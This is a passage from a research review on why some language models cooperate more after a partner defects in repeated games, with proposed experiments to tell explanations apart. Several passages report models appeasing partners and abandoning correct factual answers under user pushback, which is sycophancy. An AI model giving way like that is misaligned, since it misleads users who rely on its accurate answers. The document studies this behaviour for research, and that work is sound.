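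The behavior closest to a sound rule for calming conflict appeared in the single-round trials by Pal and colleagues. Llama made amends after its own defections, and it forgave its partner more often when both sides had defected than when only the partner had, as a model trying to end feuds might. But this means the best evidence that Llama calms conflict comes from a study in which it did not respond backwards to its partner.

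### Arguments in words

Calming may be easier to see in conversation, where hostility is explicit. In *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) had copies of a model play a buyer and a seller in an angry dispute over a jersey that the buyer had ordered online for a sick nephew. They argued over a refund, negative reviews and an apology. The researchers compared the results with 248 conversations between people in the same roles.

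Threats and appeals to rules or fairness count as competitive, and everything else as non-competitive. The escalation ratio is how often a speaker answers a non-competitive turn competitively, and the de-escalation ratio is how often they answer a competitive turn non-competitively. Claude 3.7 Sonnet strongly favoured de-escalation and rarely escalated. GPT-4o mini escalated more readily and reacted strongly to competitive turns. People mixed escalation and de-escalation more evenly.

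We can turn these ratios into a reciprocity index by treating non-competitive turns as cooperation. The rate of cooperation after a cooperative turn is then one minus the escalation ratio, and the rate after a hostile turn is the de-escalation ratio, so

*reciprocity index = 1 − (escalation ratio + de-escalation ratio)*

A speaker is inverted only if the two ratios add up to more than 100%. For example, a speaker that escalates 5% of the time and de-escalates 80% of the time has an index of 15 points, so it is very forgiving but not inverted. Claude rarely escalated, and a speaker like that has to de-escalate almost every time before its index turns negative.

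Being calm in conversation also doesn't seem to predict forgiveness in games. GPT-4o mini escalated readily in the disputes, but in Affonso's games it forgave defections about four times as often as Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison is rough because the disputes and the games used Claude models from different generations, but it suggests that a model may respond very differently to a hostile sentence and a hostile move.

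The dispute study can't separate calming from appeasement, since a gentle reply to an angry buyer both lowers the conflict and pleases the buyer. Kwon and colleagues also gave each copy a personality. Copies of GPT-4o mini and Claude escalated less when the prompt made them more agreeable, and in all three models tested, the more agreeable copies got worse deals for their own side.

### Does post-training make models more peaceful?

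If post-training taught models to calm conflict, post-trained models should be more conciliatory than their base models. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with *The Memory Curse*, tested something close to this. It compared three versions of each of seven small models: the base model, a version trained on examples of good answers, and a version with further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played seven games for 200 rounds.

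Post-training mostly reduced cooperation. When the copies could see 40 past rounds, both post-trained versions cooperated less on average than the base models in each of the six games with a clear cooperative move. The gap was especially large in a prisoner's dilemma in which players could give up some of their own payoff to benefit two others. The base models cooperated about 54% of the time, compared with 14% after training on examples and 10% after the further training.

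Longer histories also reduced cooperation more in the post-trained models. When the visible history grew from two rounds to 40, cooperation fell by about 1 point in the base models, 8 points in the models trained on examples and 11 points in those trained further. Liu and colleagues suggest that post-training may have changed the balance between withdrawing after a defection and returning to cooperation. If so, post-training made conflicts harder to end, which is the opposite of what the calming view predicts.

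However, the base models may not have been peaceful. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated about half the time, whether a gift was worth 1.1 or 2.4 times as much to the others as what the giver gave up. This looks more like indifference than a tendency to cooperate. The study also reports only how often each version cooperated overall, not how often it did so after a defection. The models it tested have only 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and training could have changed a larger model such as Llama 3.3 70B differently.

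The further training sometimes made models more cooperative in a single decision but not over a whole game. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone benefits if at least one player volunteers to make a sacrifice. The versions with further training volunteered about 3 points more often than those trained only on examples in one-off decisions, but about 7 points less often in repeated play. The difference moved in the same direction in all seven model families.

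### Crisis simulations

Simulated international crises offer another comparison, because they include actions that a model trained to be harmless should recognise as dangerous. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes an experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which eight copies of a model played different countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation.

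GPT-4-Base, the only model without training on human ratings, escalated most. This supports a weaker version of the calming view, in which post-training makes models less aggressive but doesn't teach them to calm conflict. This weaker version may also be compatible with the *COOPSHIFT* results. A model can recognise a nuclear attack as harmful from the words alone, but the moves in a matrix game are often labelled only with letters. If harmlessness training mainly affects responses to openly violent language, it should have little effect on how models play such games.

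Elbaum and Panter also describe a study by Jensen and colleagues that tested seven models on 400 foreign policy scenarios. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The calming view would predict that Llama escalates less, because it was partly inverted in the games, while the Claude family usually responds in kind.

The models in these simulations are several generations old, and their behaviour depended heavily on the set-up. Elbaum and Panter repeated the 14-day simulation with Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training. They scored each action from −2 for steps towards peace to 60 for a nuclear attack. The average score was 6.37 at a temperature of 1, a setting that makes the model's choices fairly random. It fell by 48%, to 3.33, at a temperature close to zero. Part of the drop may come from the scale, since a random choice can add many more points than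 it can subtract.

It worked better to have each copy write private thoughts, before choosing its actions, about how to reduce risk through de-escalation. This lowered the average score by 57%, to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear attacks, even though the temperature was still 1. A 50-word summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8%. Mistral 7B could therefore play more peacefully when prompted to, but it did not do so by default. Even with the instruction, the conflict grew over time, and the average score on the last day was 6.5, compared with 11.1 without it.

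## The view that the model is continuing a familiar story

An inverted agent may be continuing a familiar story. The appeasement and calming views both assume instead that it is reacting to its partner's hostility. Language models learn to predict text that is full of people who trust, cheat, forgive and take revenge. When a prompt describes two suspects or two traders and lists what each has done so far, the model may pick the move that a character in that kind of text would make next. If so, its choices would depend heavily on the wording and genre of the prompt, and only loosely on the payoffs.

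This view can explain both halves of the pattern. Moral and religious writing has many people who don't retaliate when betrayed, and crime fiction and folk tales have many tricksters who cheat a trusting partner. There is good evidence that wording and familiar scripts change how models play, but much less that they make models respond backwards.

### From a story to a move

Suppose a prompt casts the agent as a merchant whose partner has just cheated him. The model has learned from many versions of this scene, in which the merchant sometimes cheats back and sometimes forgives. The model gives each possible next word a probability, so its chance of cooperating depends on how common the forgiving versions are. Post-training shifts these probabilities towards what a helpful assistant would write, and a role description in the prompt shifts them again.

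Four kinds of character cover the possible responses to a partner's last move.

| Character | After the partner cooperates | After the partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Repays in kind | cooperates | defects |
| Turns the other cheek | cooperates | cooperates |
| Trickster | defects | defects |
| Bully who backs down when someone hits back | defects | cooperates |

Only the bully is inverted. If the model draws on the same mix of characters whatever its partner does, the forgiving characters and the tricksters have no effect on the index, which leaves

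*reciprocity index = share of repayers − share of bullies*

So the two most obvious stories, the forgiving victim and the trickster, produce inversion only if the partner's move changes which story the model continues, however common they are. If the forgiving character appears in 30% of continuations after a defection but only 20% after cooperation, and the trickster appears in the rest, the index is −10 points. A defection could cause this shift because a story about forgiveness needs a betrayal to start it, but a story about revenge needs one too.

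This view fits the finding that the two inverted models in the interrogation game mostly repeated their own last move, which the calming view has trouble explaining. Characters tend to stay in character, so a model that continues a story should mostly repeat itself. However, the four models in that study that responded in kind also tended to repeat themselves.

### People who concede to toughness

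Models could also have learned inversion from accounts of real bargaining. In *Negotiation Behavior* (1981), the psychologist Dean Pruitt discussed the mismatching that Griessmair and Druckman later studied. Negotiators often lower their demands when the other side is tough and raise them when it seems soft, because they treat its behaviour as a sign of how much it will concede.

Anger can have a similar effect. In *The Interpersonal Effects of Anger and Happiness in Negotiations* (2004), Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead had people negotiate by computer with an opponent who expressed anger, happiness or neither. People conceded more to the angry opponent than to the happy one because they took the anger as a sign that the opponent was close to its limit. The effect disappeared when the opponent made large concessions. Anger can also backfire when it is faked. *The Consequences of Faking Anger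 in Negotiations* (Côté, Hideg and Van Kleef, 2013) found that people demanded more from negotiators who faked anger, because they trusted those negotiators less.

These responses make sense when the other side's limit is hidden. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prompt states all the payoffs, so a defection reveals no hidden limit. A model that gave way there would be copying how people respond to toughness where their reason for doing so doesn't apply. We would expect this kind of mistake from a model that follows a story more than payoffs.

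But models often fail to reproduce human behaviour in these games. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, compared 12 open-weight models with published results from experiments with people. In a public goods game, eight of the 11 models with enough data began by contributing about half their tokens, as people do. People contribute less as the game goes on, but only one of the 11 models did so.

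The results for punishment are more relevant to inversion. People contribute more when other players can punish them, so they do sometimes give way to hostile acts. In four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare, the option to punish lowered final contributions, by as much as 53% of a player's tokens. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment. If these models were continuing the human record, their contributions should have risen.

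### The same payoffs in a different story

The most direct test of whether stories matter is to change the story and keep the payoffs the same. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) gives two sets of instructions for a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, both with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. One set names the game and calls the moves "Cooperate" and "Defect". In the other, the model chooses whether to "cooperate fairly with the other person" or "exploit the other person for personal gain". Both tell the model to maximise its total points, so a model that chose its moves only by their payoffs would play the same way with either set.

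*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared neutral wording, moral wording and wording about risk, with 30 runs of each. The main model was GPT-5.2. Moral wording led to the most cooperation, and when two copies of the model played each other, it also raised their average score.

In *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) used a much wider range of stories. They had Llama 3.3 70B write scenes around a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, on topics from fifth-century politics to sport. The partner was an ally, an enemy or a neutral acquaintance. There were 100 scenes for each combination of topic, partner and world (real or imaginary), and the models saw each scene twice, with the labels of the two options swapped.

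| Partner in the story | Llama 3.3 70B cooperated | GPT-4o cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 54% | 72% |
| Neutral | 49% | 61% |
| Enemy | 40% | 44% |

The setting sometimes mattered even more than the partner. GPT-4o cooperated with allies 98% of the time in stories about real fifth-century politics, but only 37% of the time when the same topic was moved to an imaginary world. Choices varied just as much in scenes that the models identified as a prisoner's dilemma. However, the scenes described the outcomes in words rather than numbers, so some of them may have changed the payoffs as well as the setting.

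These results show that stories affect behavior, but in the opposite direction from inversion. Llama 3.3 70B, the one inverted model in Affonso's study, cooperated 14 points less with enemies than with allies. Calling a partner an enemy is different from having it defect, but if hostility tended to bring up stories of forgiveness, some sign of that should appear here.

Most models defect when a prisoner's dilemma comes without a story. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) gave models 490 prisoner's dilemmas that consisted only of payoffs, and on average they defected 91% of the time. In another test, it added explicit payoffs to realistic scenarios based on the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own move. Across 14 models, adding the payoffs raised the share of choices that fit a Nash equilibrium by 7.7 percentage points and lowered the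 share that gave the best total for both players by 10.6 points.

On the story view, a list of payoffs makes the prompt look like a game theory exercise, where the textbook answer is to defect. But the list also makes the incentive to defect easier to see, so the result fits equally well with the view that the model is calculating its best move.

*Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that describing a game as sharing between friends raises cooperation by 31 points compared with describing it as business. The estimate covers three models and four games, but it comes from rates reconstructed from earlier publications, not from new experiments.

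All of these comparisons measure how often a model cooperates, not how it responds to its partner's last move. A friendlier story could raise cooperation by the same amount whether the partner had just cooperated or defected, which would leave the reciprocity index unchanged.

### Playing a role

Researchers can also change the story by giving the model a character to play. In early experiments, GPT-3.5 could to some extent turn descriptions of altruistic and selfish characters into suitable moves, but it had more trouble when its behaviour was supposed to depend on what the partner did.

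A more recent paper, *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026), used 20 much richer characters, including a woman who forgives easily, a student who gives in under pressure and a man who retaliates when betrayed. Four small open models played each character in a 15-round prisoner's dilemma against GPT-4.1 mini, which had no backstory. Both players spoke in Portuguese before each move.

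Both sides cooperated in about 74% of the 2,400 rounds. Phi-4 and Ministral 3B cooperated throughout most of their games, so their characters made little visible difference. The two Gemma models varied more. Across all the models, trusting and dutiful characters cooperated most consistently, while the two characters that Leon and colleagues classed as analytical were more likely to exploit their partner.

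Talk about friendship tended to go with cooperation, and talk about money or revenge was more common when someone defected. The theme of the conversation may have shaped the moves, but ordinary reciprocity could also explain the link with revenge, because a player who has just been cheated has a reason both to talk about revenge and to take it. The partner also rarely exploited the characters, so the forgiving ones had few occasions to forgive.

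The GPT-3.5 experiments and this one suggest that a role can change how much some models cooperate. Neither shows that a role makes a model respond sensibly to its partner, or that it makes a model respond backwards.

### Following the textbook instead of the game

Other experiments show models using a familiar version of a situation in place of the one in the prompt. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told models playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma how similar their partner's decision-making was to their own, from 0% to 100%. In one version, they described only how each player ranked the four outcomes, without numerical payoffs. The models filled in numbers anyway in their written reasoning, usually the standard 3, 2, 1 and 0 or a rescaled version of them.

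Using familiar payoffs in place of a ranking, as the models did, can affect the answer. Suppose the model treats a similarity of *s* as the chance that its partner makes the same choice, and assumes that the partner otherwise defects. With the standard payoffs, cooperating then earns 2*s* on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when *s* is above 50%. With payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0, which have the same ranking, cooperating is better when *s* is above 20%.

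The wording also affected some models. Kundu and colleagues replaced "similar" with "different" and reversed the percentages, which kept the information the same. Claude Haiku 4.5 then stopped cooperating altogether, and Gemma 4 31B stopped cooperating unless the prompt gave the difference as 0%. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini hardly changed.

Bin Tareaf used the ultimatum game to test whether models follow a familiar script. One player proposes how to split 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Normally a rejection leaves both with nothing, but people still tend to reject offers below about a third of the total. In the altered version, the responder got 40 points for rejecting, so rejecting any offer below 40 earned more than accepting it. Each model saw nine different offers, from 10 to 50 points, 20 times each.

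Only one of the 12 models, a small version of DeepSeek R1 and the only one trained for reasoning, switched from rejecting to accepting at 40. Qwen3 32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which is close to the human habit and lost it a few points each time. Qwen3 8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when it could have had 40. That looks more like not responding to the situation than like following the human script.

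In another variant, Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating was always best. Qwen3 32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. Defecting at the end is standard in the original game, but it gained nothing here. Three of the ten models that Bin Tareaf could assess showed this pattern.

Larger models can also stick to a description after it stops being true. In *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026) had four models repeatedly choose whether to play rock–paper–scissors against Sam or Alex. For the first 40 trials, one opponent was much easier to beat, and the model had a 70% chance of winning against them. The odds then reversed for another 40 trials. In some runs, the prompt described the initially easier opponent, for example by stating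 that Sam was not very good at the game.

All four models were slow to adjust after reading such a description. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast hardly changed their choices, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash adapted better. Extended reasoning affected each model differently and generally did little to solve the problem. A model in a negotiation might similarly keep treating a partner as friendly because the prompt introduced it that way.

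But an agent that goes on trusting a "friend" whatever the friend does is flat, not inverted.

### Fixed words and changing numbers

Han and colleagues offer four explanations for why rescaling the penalties changed how models played. Two of them are close to the story view, though all four concern rescaling rather than inversion. One is that the crime story, the persona and the stated goal stay the same while the penalties grow or shrink, so the numbers may carry more or less weight relative to the words. The other is that models have learned from human writing how people behave when more is at stake, but reproduce that behavior in a distorted form.

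The distortion would have to be large. Raising the stakes in a given game usually has a modest effect on people and tends to move them in the same direction. The models moved in different directions, and much of the change came at or below the baseline penalties, where a person would see little difference in the stakes.

The remaining two explanations don't involve stories. One is that payoffs below 1 are rare in text, and models split them into different tokens than whole numbers. In a small check with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, writing the same penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed cooperation by about 1 percentage point, while making the penalties ten times larger changed it by about 10. So the number of decimal places is probably not the cause. The other explanation is that companies differ in their post-training, which could be why Grok 4.20 and Qwen3 235B reversed the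 persona instruction at every scale. Han and colleagues say that all four explanations could be partly right and that their experiment can't separate them.

If small numbers influence a model less, that might explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reversed the persona instruction only when the penalties were small. The models would then rely on the crime story to interpret "cooperative", and might take it to mean helping the police. With larger penalties, the payoffs would make it clearer that cooperating meant protecting the other suspect. Han and colleagues suggest removing the story but keeping the numbers, which would help to test this.

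### A story for every result

The main weakness of the story view is that it can fit almost any result. Mixes of the four characters described earlier can reproduce any pair of cooperation rates. The table gives one mix that matches Llama 3.3 70B in Affonso's study and another that matches Claude Opus 4.6.

| Character | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Repays in kind | 0% | 88.3% |
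| Turns the other cheek | 14.3% | 4.5% |
| Trickster | 77.8% | 7.2% |
| Bully | 7.9% | 0% |

Other mixes of characters would fit Llama's results equally well, such as 10% repayers, 4.3% forgivers, 67.8% tricksters and 17.9% bullies. This account fits an inverted model and a strong reciprocator equally well, so it doesn't explain either until someone can show which characters the model is drawing on without looking at its moves.

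The same problem arises in the interrogation game. Qwen3 235B was more likely to stay loyal after a betrayal than after mutual loyalty, which could fit the role of a devoted accomplice in a crime story. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite went on exploiting a loyal partner more often than one that had retaliated, which could fit the role of a bully. But both models read the same prompts, and nothing in those prompts suggests which role each would play.

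The results from Affonso's prompts are even harder for this view to explain, because those prompts contain hardly any story. The closest familiar text is an explanation of game theory, where the usual advice is to defect or to play tit-for-tat, and neither strategy gives a negative index.

The layout of a prompt can also change how a model plays, even when the story stays the same. Ye and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the same character, a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff, as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. Against a partner that always cooperated, the model scored 2 points more per round with the table than with the paragraph. This is the full difference between always cooperating, which earns 3 points per round, and exploiting the partner by always defecting, which earns 5.

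When copies of the model played each other, they cooperated 76 points less with the list than with the paragraph. The gap between formats was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, about 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only about 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. Similarly, Llama 3.1 8B cooperated 40 points less in Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma when the prompt listed the two moves in the opposite order.

Someone defending the story view could reply that a table belongs to a different genre from a paragraph, one more associated with calculation. That might be true, but the view would then cover every kind of sensitivity to prompts. Most changes of form also had little effect. In Bin Tareaf's study, they made a clear difference in 8 of 71 comparisons, while more substantial changes, such as moral wording or a selfish character, did so in 56 of 111. Ye and colleagues found that changing the format of the move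 history usually changed cooperation by less than 10 points. These results favour a version of the view where models respond mainly to what the text is about.

Models also appear to pay attention to payoffs. Kundu and colleagues raised what each player gained from the other's cooperation, which lowered the similarity above which cooperating gives the higher expected payoff from 50% to 20% in one version and to about 10% in another. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B had needed a similarity of about 60% to 80% to cooperate fully, but with the new payoffs they cooperated almost every time from 10% to 30% upwards. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10, which should make no difference, had no clear effect. These models may have taken payoffs from a textbook when the prompt left them out, but they used the prompt's payoffs when it included them.

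The strong reciprocity of most recent models is also a problem for this view. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both had reciprocity indices above 80 points in Affonso's tests, so they followed the history of the game closely and responded to it in the ordinary way. A loose sense of genre would not obviously produce such consistent play.

Defenders of the story view can best reply that repaying people in kind is itself one of the most familiar stories. Friends return favours, betrayed partners take revenge, and many books and articles recommend tit-for-tat. A model that continued the most common story would therefore reciprocate strongly, and no one could tell from reciprocity alone whether it calculated the best move or copied it. But if reciprocity is the common story, defenders still have to explain why Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B would follow a rarer one when their competitors, presumably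 trained on much of the same kind of text, mostly reciprocate.

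## Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

The four views differ on what an inverted agent is responding to. On the artefact view, it isn't responding to its partner at all. On the appeasement view, it responds to the partner's displeasure. On the calming view, it responds to the level of conflict, whoever is unhappy. On the story view, the partner's move matters only because it changes how a scene of that kind usually continues. The views also differ on where the behaviour comes from, since appeasement and calming would come from post-training, whereas a base model could already continue stories.

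Researchers can vary each of these separately. The table shows how much inversion each view predicts, except in the row on advice. In every row after the first, the partner still moves at random, so the artefact view predicts no inversion.

| Manipulation | Artefact | Appeasement | Calming conflict | Familiar story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's moves drawn at random in one game | none | remains | remains | remains |
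| Partner is a user, another agent or a coin | none | strongest with a user, none with a coin | similar with a user or an agent, none with a coin | depends on the part the partner plays in the scene |
| Defection is angry, neutral or accidental | none | strong if angry, weak if accidental | strong if angry, remains if accidental | anger could bring up revenge or forgiveness |
| Model advises a client who wants revenge | no prediction | recommends revenge | recommends peace | follows the usual script for an adviser |
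| Same payoffs as a bare table, a business deal or a revenge story | none | little change | little change | large change, perhaps a reversal |
| Yielding costs more | none | shrinks | shrinks | little change |
| Base model compared with post-trained version | none in either | appears or grows after post-training | appears or grows after post-training | already present in the base model |
| Sycophancy strengthened inside the model | none | grows | little change | little change |

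The predictions in the story column are the least constrained, because a story can fit almost any result after the fact. Experimenters can set the predictions in advance by having the model continue each scene as prose, in separate runs, before it plays the game. The mix of characters in those continuations predicts an index for the scene, which can be checked against the index measured in the game.

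### A partner that moves at random

The first experiment uses one prisoner's dilemma, with a simple program as the model's partner. In each round, the program cooperates or defects with equal probability, whatever the model has done. Researchers then compare how often the model cooperates after the program cooperates and after it defects.

This removes the artefacts described earlier, because there is only one game and the partner's moves don't depend on the model's.

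Affonso included a random script, but Llama 3.3 70B presumably played it only 20 times across the four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. That gives about 180 usable responses and a margin of error of about 11 points either way, which is too wide to detect a gap of 8 points. The single-round trials by Pal and colleagues are the closest precedent, but they left out the longer history of a real game.

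A random partner never rewards cooperation, so a model that learns this should defect in every round, which would hide an inversion. Researchers should therefore analyze early and late rounds separately.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) reports a partly random version of this experiment. Copies of Llama 4 on a grid of 625 players each played a form of the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. The moves were called green and brown to make the game harder to recognise. After defecting, a copy was less likely to cooperate if more of its neighbours had cooperated. This makes Llama 4 a fifth model with some sign of inversion, though only after its own defections.

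The pattern remained when random players replaced 20% of the copies, but most neighbours were still copies that could react to one another. When the researchers reshuffled the neighbours every round, the response after a defection was flatter and close to that of people in an earlier experiment, so reactive neighbours may explain part of the result.

### Changing the partner, the tone and the role

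If the inversion persists when the partner plays at random, the next step is to vary whether the prompt describes the partner as the user, another agent, or a player whose moves are decided by a coin flip. In the coin version, a real player should still collect the points, so that a defection does the same damage but nobody chose it. If the inversion remains in that version, it can't come from placating someone. The model may instead be continuing a pattern of letters or misreading the game.

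Changing the partner's name probably wouldn't be enough to tell the explanations apart, since Sun and colleagues found that it made little difference to how often a model gave way. A better test would put the partner's messages in the user turn in some games and include the partner only in a report of past moves in others.

The partner's tone and moves should also vary independently. A partner can defect politely, or cooperate while complaining about the last round. An appeasing model should respond to complaints, even when they come with cooperation. A calming model should respond to both complaints and defections, since either can make a conflict worse. Accidental defections would further separate the two explanations. A partner who apologises for a slip isn't displeased, so there is nothing to appease, but retaliating could still start a feud. This version should have only one defection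 per game, because repeated defections wouldn't seem accidental.

The closest evidence on tone comes from questions with factual answers. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) challenged correct answers from two very small models in four ways. In one challenge the user asked whether the model was sure, and in another the user said the answer had upset them. Llama 3.2 1B switched to a wrong answer 38% of the time after the plain question and 52% after the emotional challenge. Qwen 2.5 1.5B switched more often after the plain question (50%) than after the emotional challenge (38%). Both differences remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

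The emotional challenge expressed more hurt than anger and involved no bargaining. Still, given this result, one model's response to an angry partner may be a poor predictor of another's. The result also suggests that researchers should test the inverted models themselves instead of a convenient substitute.

Scoring is harder when the partner and the model talk. Aamir and Bin Adil found that searching each reply for the correct answer underestimated how often models gave way by 18 and 24 percentage points, because a model often mentions the right answer while abandoning it. In a negotiation, researchers should likewise score the final offer and ignore any conciliatory phrases around it.

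Changing the model's role would distinguish appeasement from calming most clearly. The model could advise players whose partners have just defected, with half the players wanting revenge and half wanting peace. Only a calming model should recommend peace to both groups. As a mediator, the model would have no client, so an appeasing model should favour whichever side complains more, while a calming model should propose mutual cooperation whoever complains.

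### Changing the story and the cost

Researchers can test the story view by presenting the same numbers as a bare table, a business deal or a tale of revenge. Affonso registered a version of this test with different cover stories, goals and personalities, but did not run it at scale. The framing studies described earlier mostly measured only overall cooperation.

Single words can affect play as much as whole stories. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had copies of a model play a 50-round prisoner's dilemma. When the moves were called "Cooperate" and "Defect" and the model had to answer directly, Llama 3 70B and two large Qwen models cooperated in every round. They no longer did so when neutral labels replaced those words. A test of stories should therefore use the same neutral labels in every version. The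 large models also stopped cooperating against the smaller Llama 3 8B, which usually defected, so even they responded to defection in the ordinary direction.

Pal and colleagues added one of nine short instructions to their single-round trials, and none made Llama 3.3 70B respond backwards to its partner. When told to get more points than the other agent, it played grim trigger, cooperating only after mutual cooperation. When told to be a saint, it cooperated after every outcome except being exploited. Both rules have a reciprocity index of 50 points if the four possible previous rounds count equally. Researchers should therefore report the cooperation rate after each of the four, because very different rules can have the same index.

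Experiments also need to account for how much a model gives up by cooperating, because in the standard payoffs this depends on the partner's move. Cooperating loses 2 points if the partner cooperates (3 instead of 5), but only 1 point if the partner defects (0 instead of 1). A model would therefore look slightly inverted if it expected the partner to repeat the partner's last move and cooperated less when it had more to lose by cooperating. This can't explain the inversions in the interrogation game used by Han and colleagues, where the loss from cooperating is smaller against a cooperator (2) than against a defector (4).

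Pal and colleagues also used a set of payoffs that avoids the problem. Mutual cooperation earns 10 points, mutual defection earns *x*, defecting alone earns 10 + *x* and cooperating alone earns nothing. A player who cooperates gives up exactly *x* points whatever the partner does, and researchers can raise *x* without changing anything else. Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated when *x* was zero. At higher values of *x*, it cooperated less after mutual defection, but how often it cooperated after being exploited rose and fell irregularly. An experiment with only two values of *x* could therefore give a misleading answer.

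### What the model expects

A model may choose in an ordinary way and still respond backwards, because it has the wrong idea of what its partner will do next. Suppose a model tries to match its partner's next move, and is 60 percentage points more likely to cooperate when it expects cooperation than when it expects defection. If it believes that partners tend to alternate, it might expect cooperation 43% of the time after the partner cooperated and 56% of the time after the partner defected. Its index would then be 60% of −13 points, or −7.8 points, which is almost exactly Llama's.

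Researchers can check whether the model mispredicts its partner by asking it to predict the partner's next move. Asking before the model chooses its own move could change that choice, so researchers can run two identical copies of the conversation up to that point, then ask for a move in one and a prediction in the other. If the prompt says the partner chooses by flipping a fair coin, the correct prediction is always a 50% chance of each move, and any other answer is a mistake.

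Experimenters should also ask the model what it expects the partner to do in the following round if the model cooperates now, and if it defects. In the prisoner's dilemma, only an effect on later rounds can justify cooperating, so a model that yields to restore cooperation should expect yielding to work. If it yields even though it expects the partner to keep defecting either way, appeasement or a familiar script becomes a more likely explanation.

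There is some reason to suspect that post-trained models expect the wrong things from their partners. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested how well models predicted 10,050 decisions that people made in repeated games. Base models predicted better than their post-trained versions in 213 of 235 comparisons. The post-trained models did better in the first round of the bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games, when there was no history yet. The researchers suggest that post-training makes models expect people to behave as they should, but people in repeated games often retaliate or bluff. The study only tested predictions about people, so a model might do better with a partner of its own kind.

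Expectations and choices also seem to be partly separate inside a model. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, altered the internal activity of Qwen 2.5 7B to make it more altruistic, or to make it expect more altruism from others. The second change affected its predictions about the other player more than the first did. Researchers could use the same method to make an inverted model expect a partner to repeat its last move, and see whether the inversion disappears.

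### Base and post-trained versions

Comparing a model before and after post-training would test whether the behaviour came from post-training or was already there. Han and colleagues suggest this comparison for their results on payoff size, but it would work equally well for inversion.

Base models don't naturally answer questions. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart instead gave each model a description of the game that stopped just before the decision, then read the probabilities it assigned to the possible next words. When the description had a less structured ending, the probability that base models assigned to valid answers fell from about 90% to below 10%.

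The researchers also separated the effect of training from that of the prompt's layout. Post-trained models are usually given text arranged as a conversation, while base models are given plain text, so a difference in inversion might come from the layout alone. The researchers tested the base and post-trained versions with both layouts, and the base models had an advantage of about five to one in each.

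If the base model already responds backwards, post-training can't be the only cause, and the story view becomes more likely. If the inversion appears only after post-training, appeasement and calming become more likely. If the base model ignores the stakes, as those in *COOPSHIFT* seemed to, the experiment would settle little, because the model's behavior wouldn't show what it learned about betrayal from its training text.

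Testing models at training stages between the base and post-trained versions would help narrow down the explanations, since appeasement learned from human ratings should grow when training on ratings begins. Llama 3.1 8B is convenient for this test because both its base and post-trained versions are public, though it is inverted only on the narrower measure.

Altered models allow a rougher comparison. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tested two versions of Llama 3.1 that other developers had modified to weaken their alignment training. These versions cooperated at different rates from the originals, so alignment training affects play in some way. But the results cover only overall cooperation, not how the models responded to a partner.

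### Steering the model from inside

Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity while it runs. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers collect the activations when the model gives way to someone and when it holds firm, average each set, and subtract one average from the other. The result, *w*, is a direction linked to giving way. They can then replace an activation *h* with

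*h* + *αw*

where a positive *α* strengthens the tendency and a negative one weakens it. If appeasement causes the inversion, strengthening the direction should raise cooperation after defection more than after cooperation. A model that cooperates more in both cases has only become more agreeable.

Researchers can easily find a direction that means nothing, because each activation contains far more numbers than there are examples. In a pilot by Aamir and Bin Adil, a direction for giving way in Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 0.81 on the questions used to calculate it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but only 0.53 on questions left out of the calculation. With more data, the best scores on held-out questions were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama 3.2 1B, well below the 0.70 minimum that the researchers had set in advance for steering. The same procedure scored 1.0 at detecting something obvious,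 whether the prompt contained any pushback, so it could find a real direction when there was one.

The right place to steer may also vary. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), Aamir and Bin Adil compared several parts of two small models and reported that steering worked only in a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information between different parts of the text.

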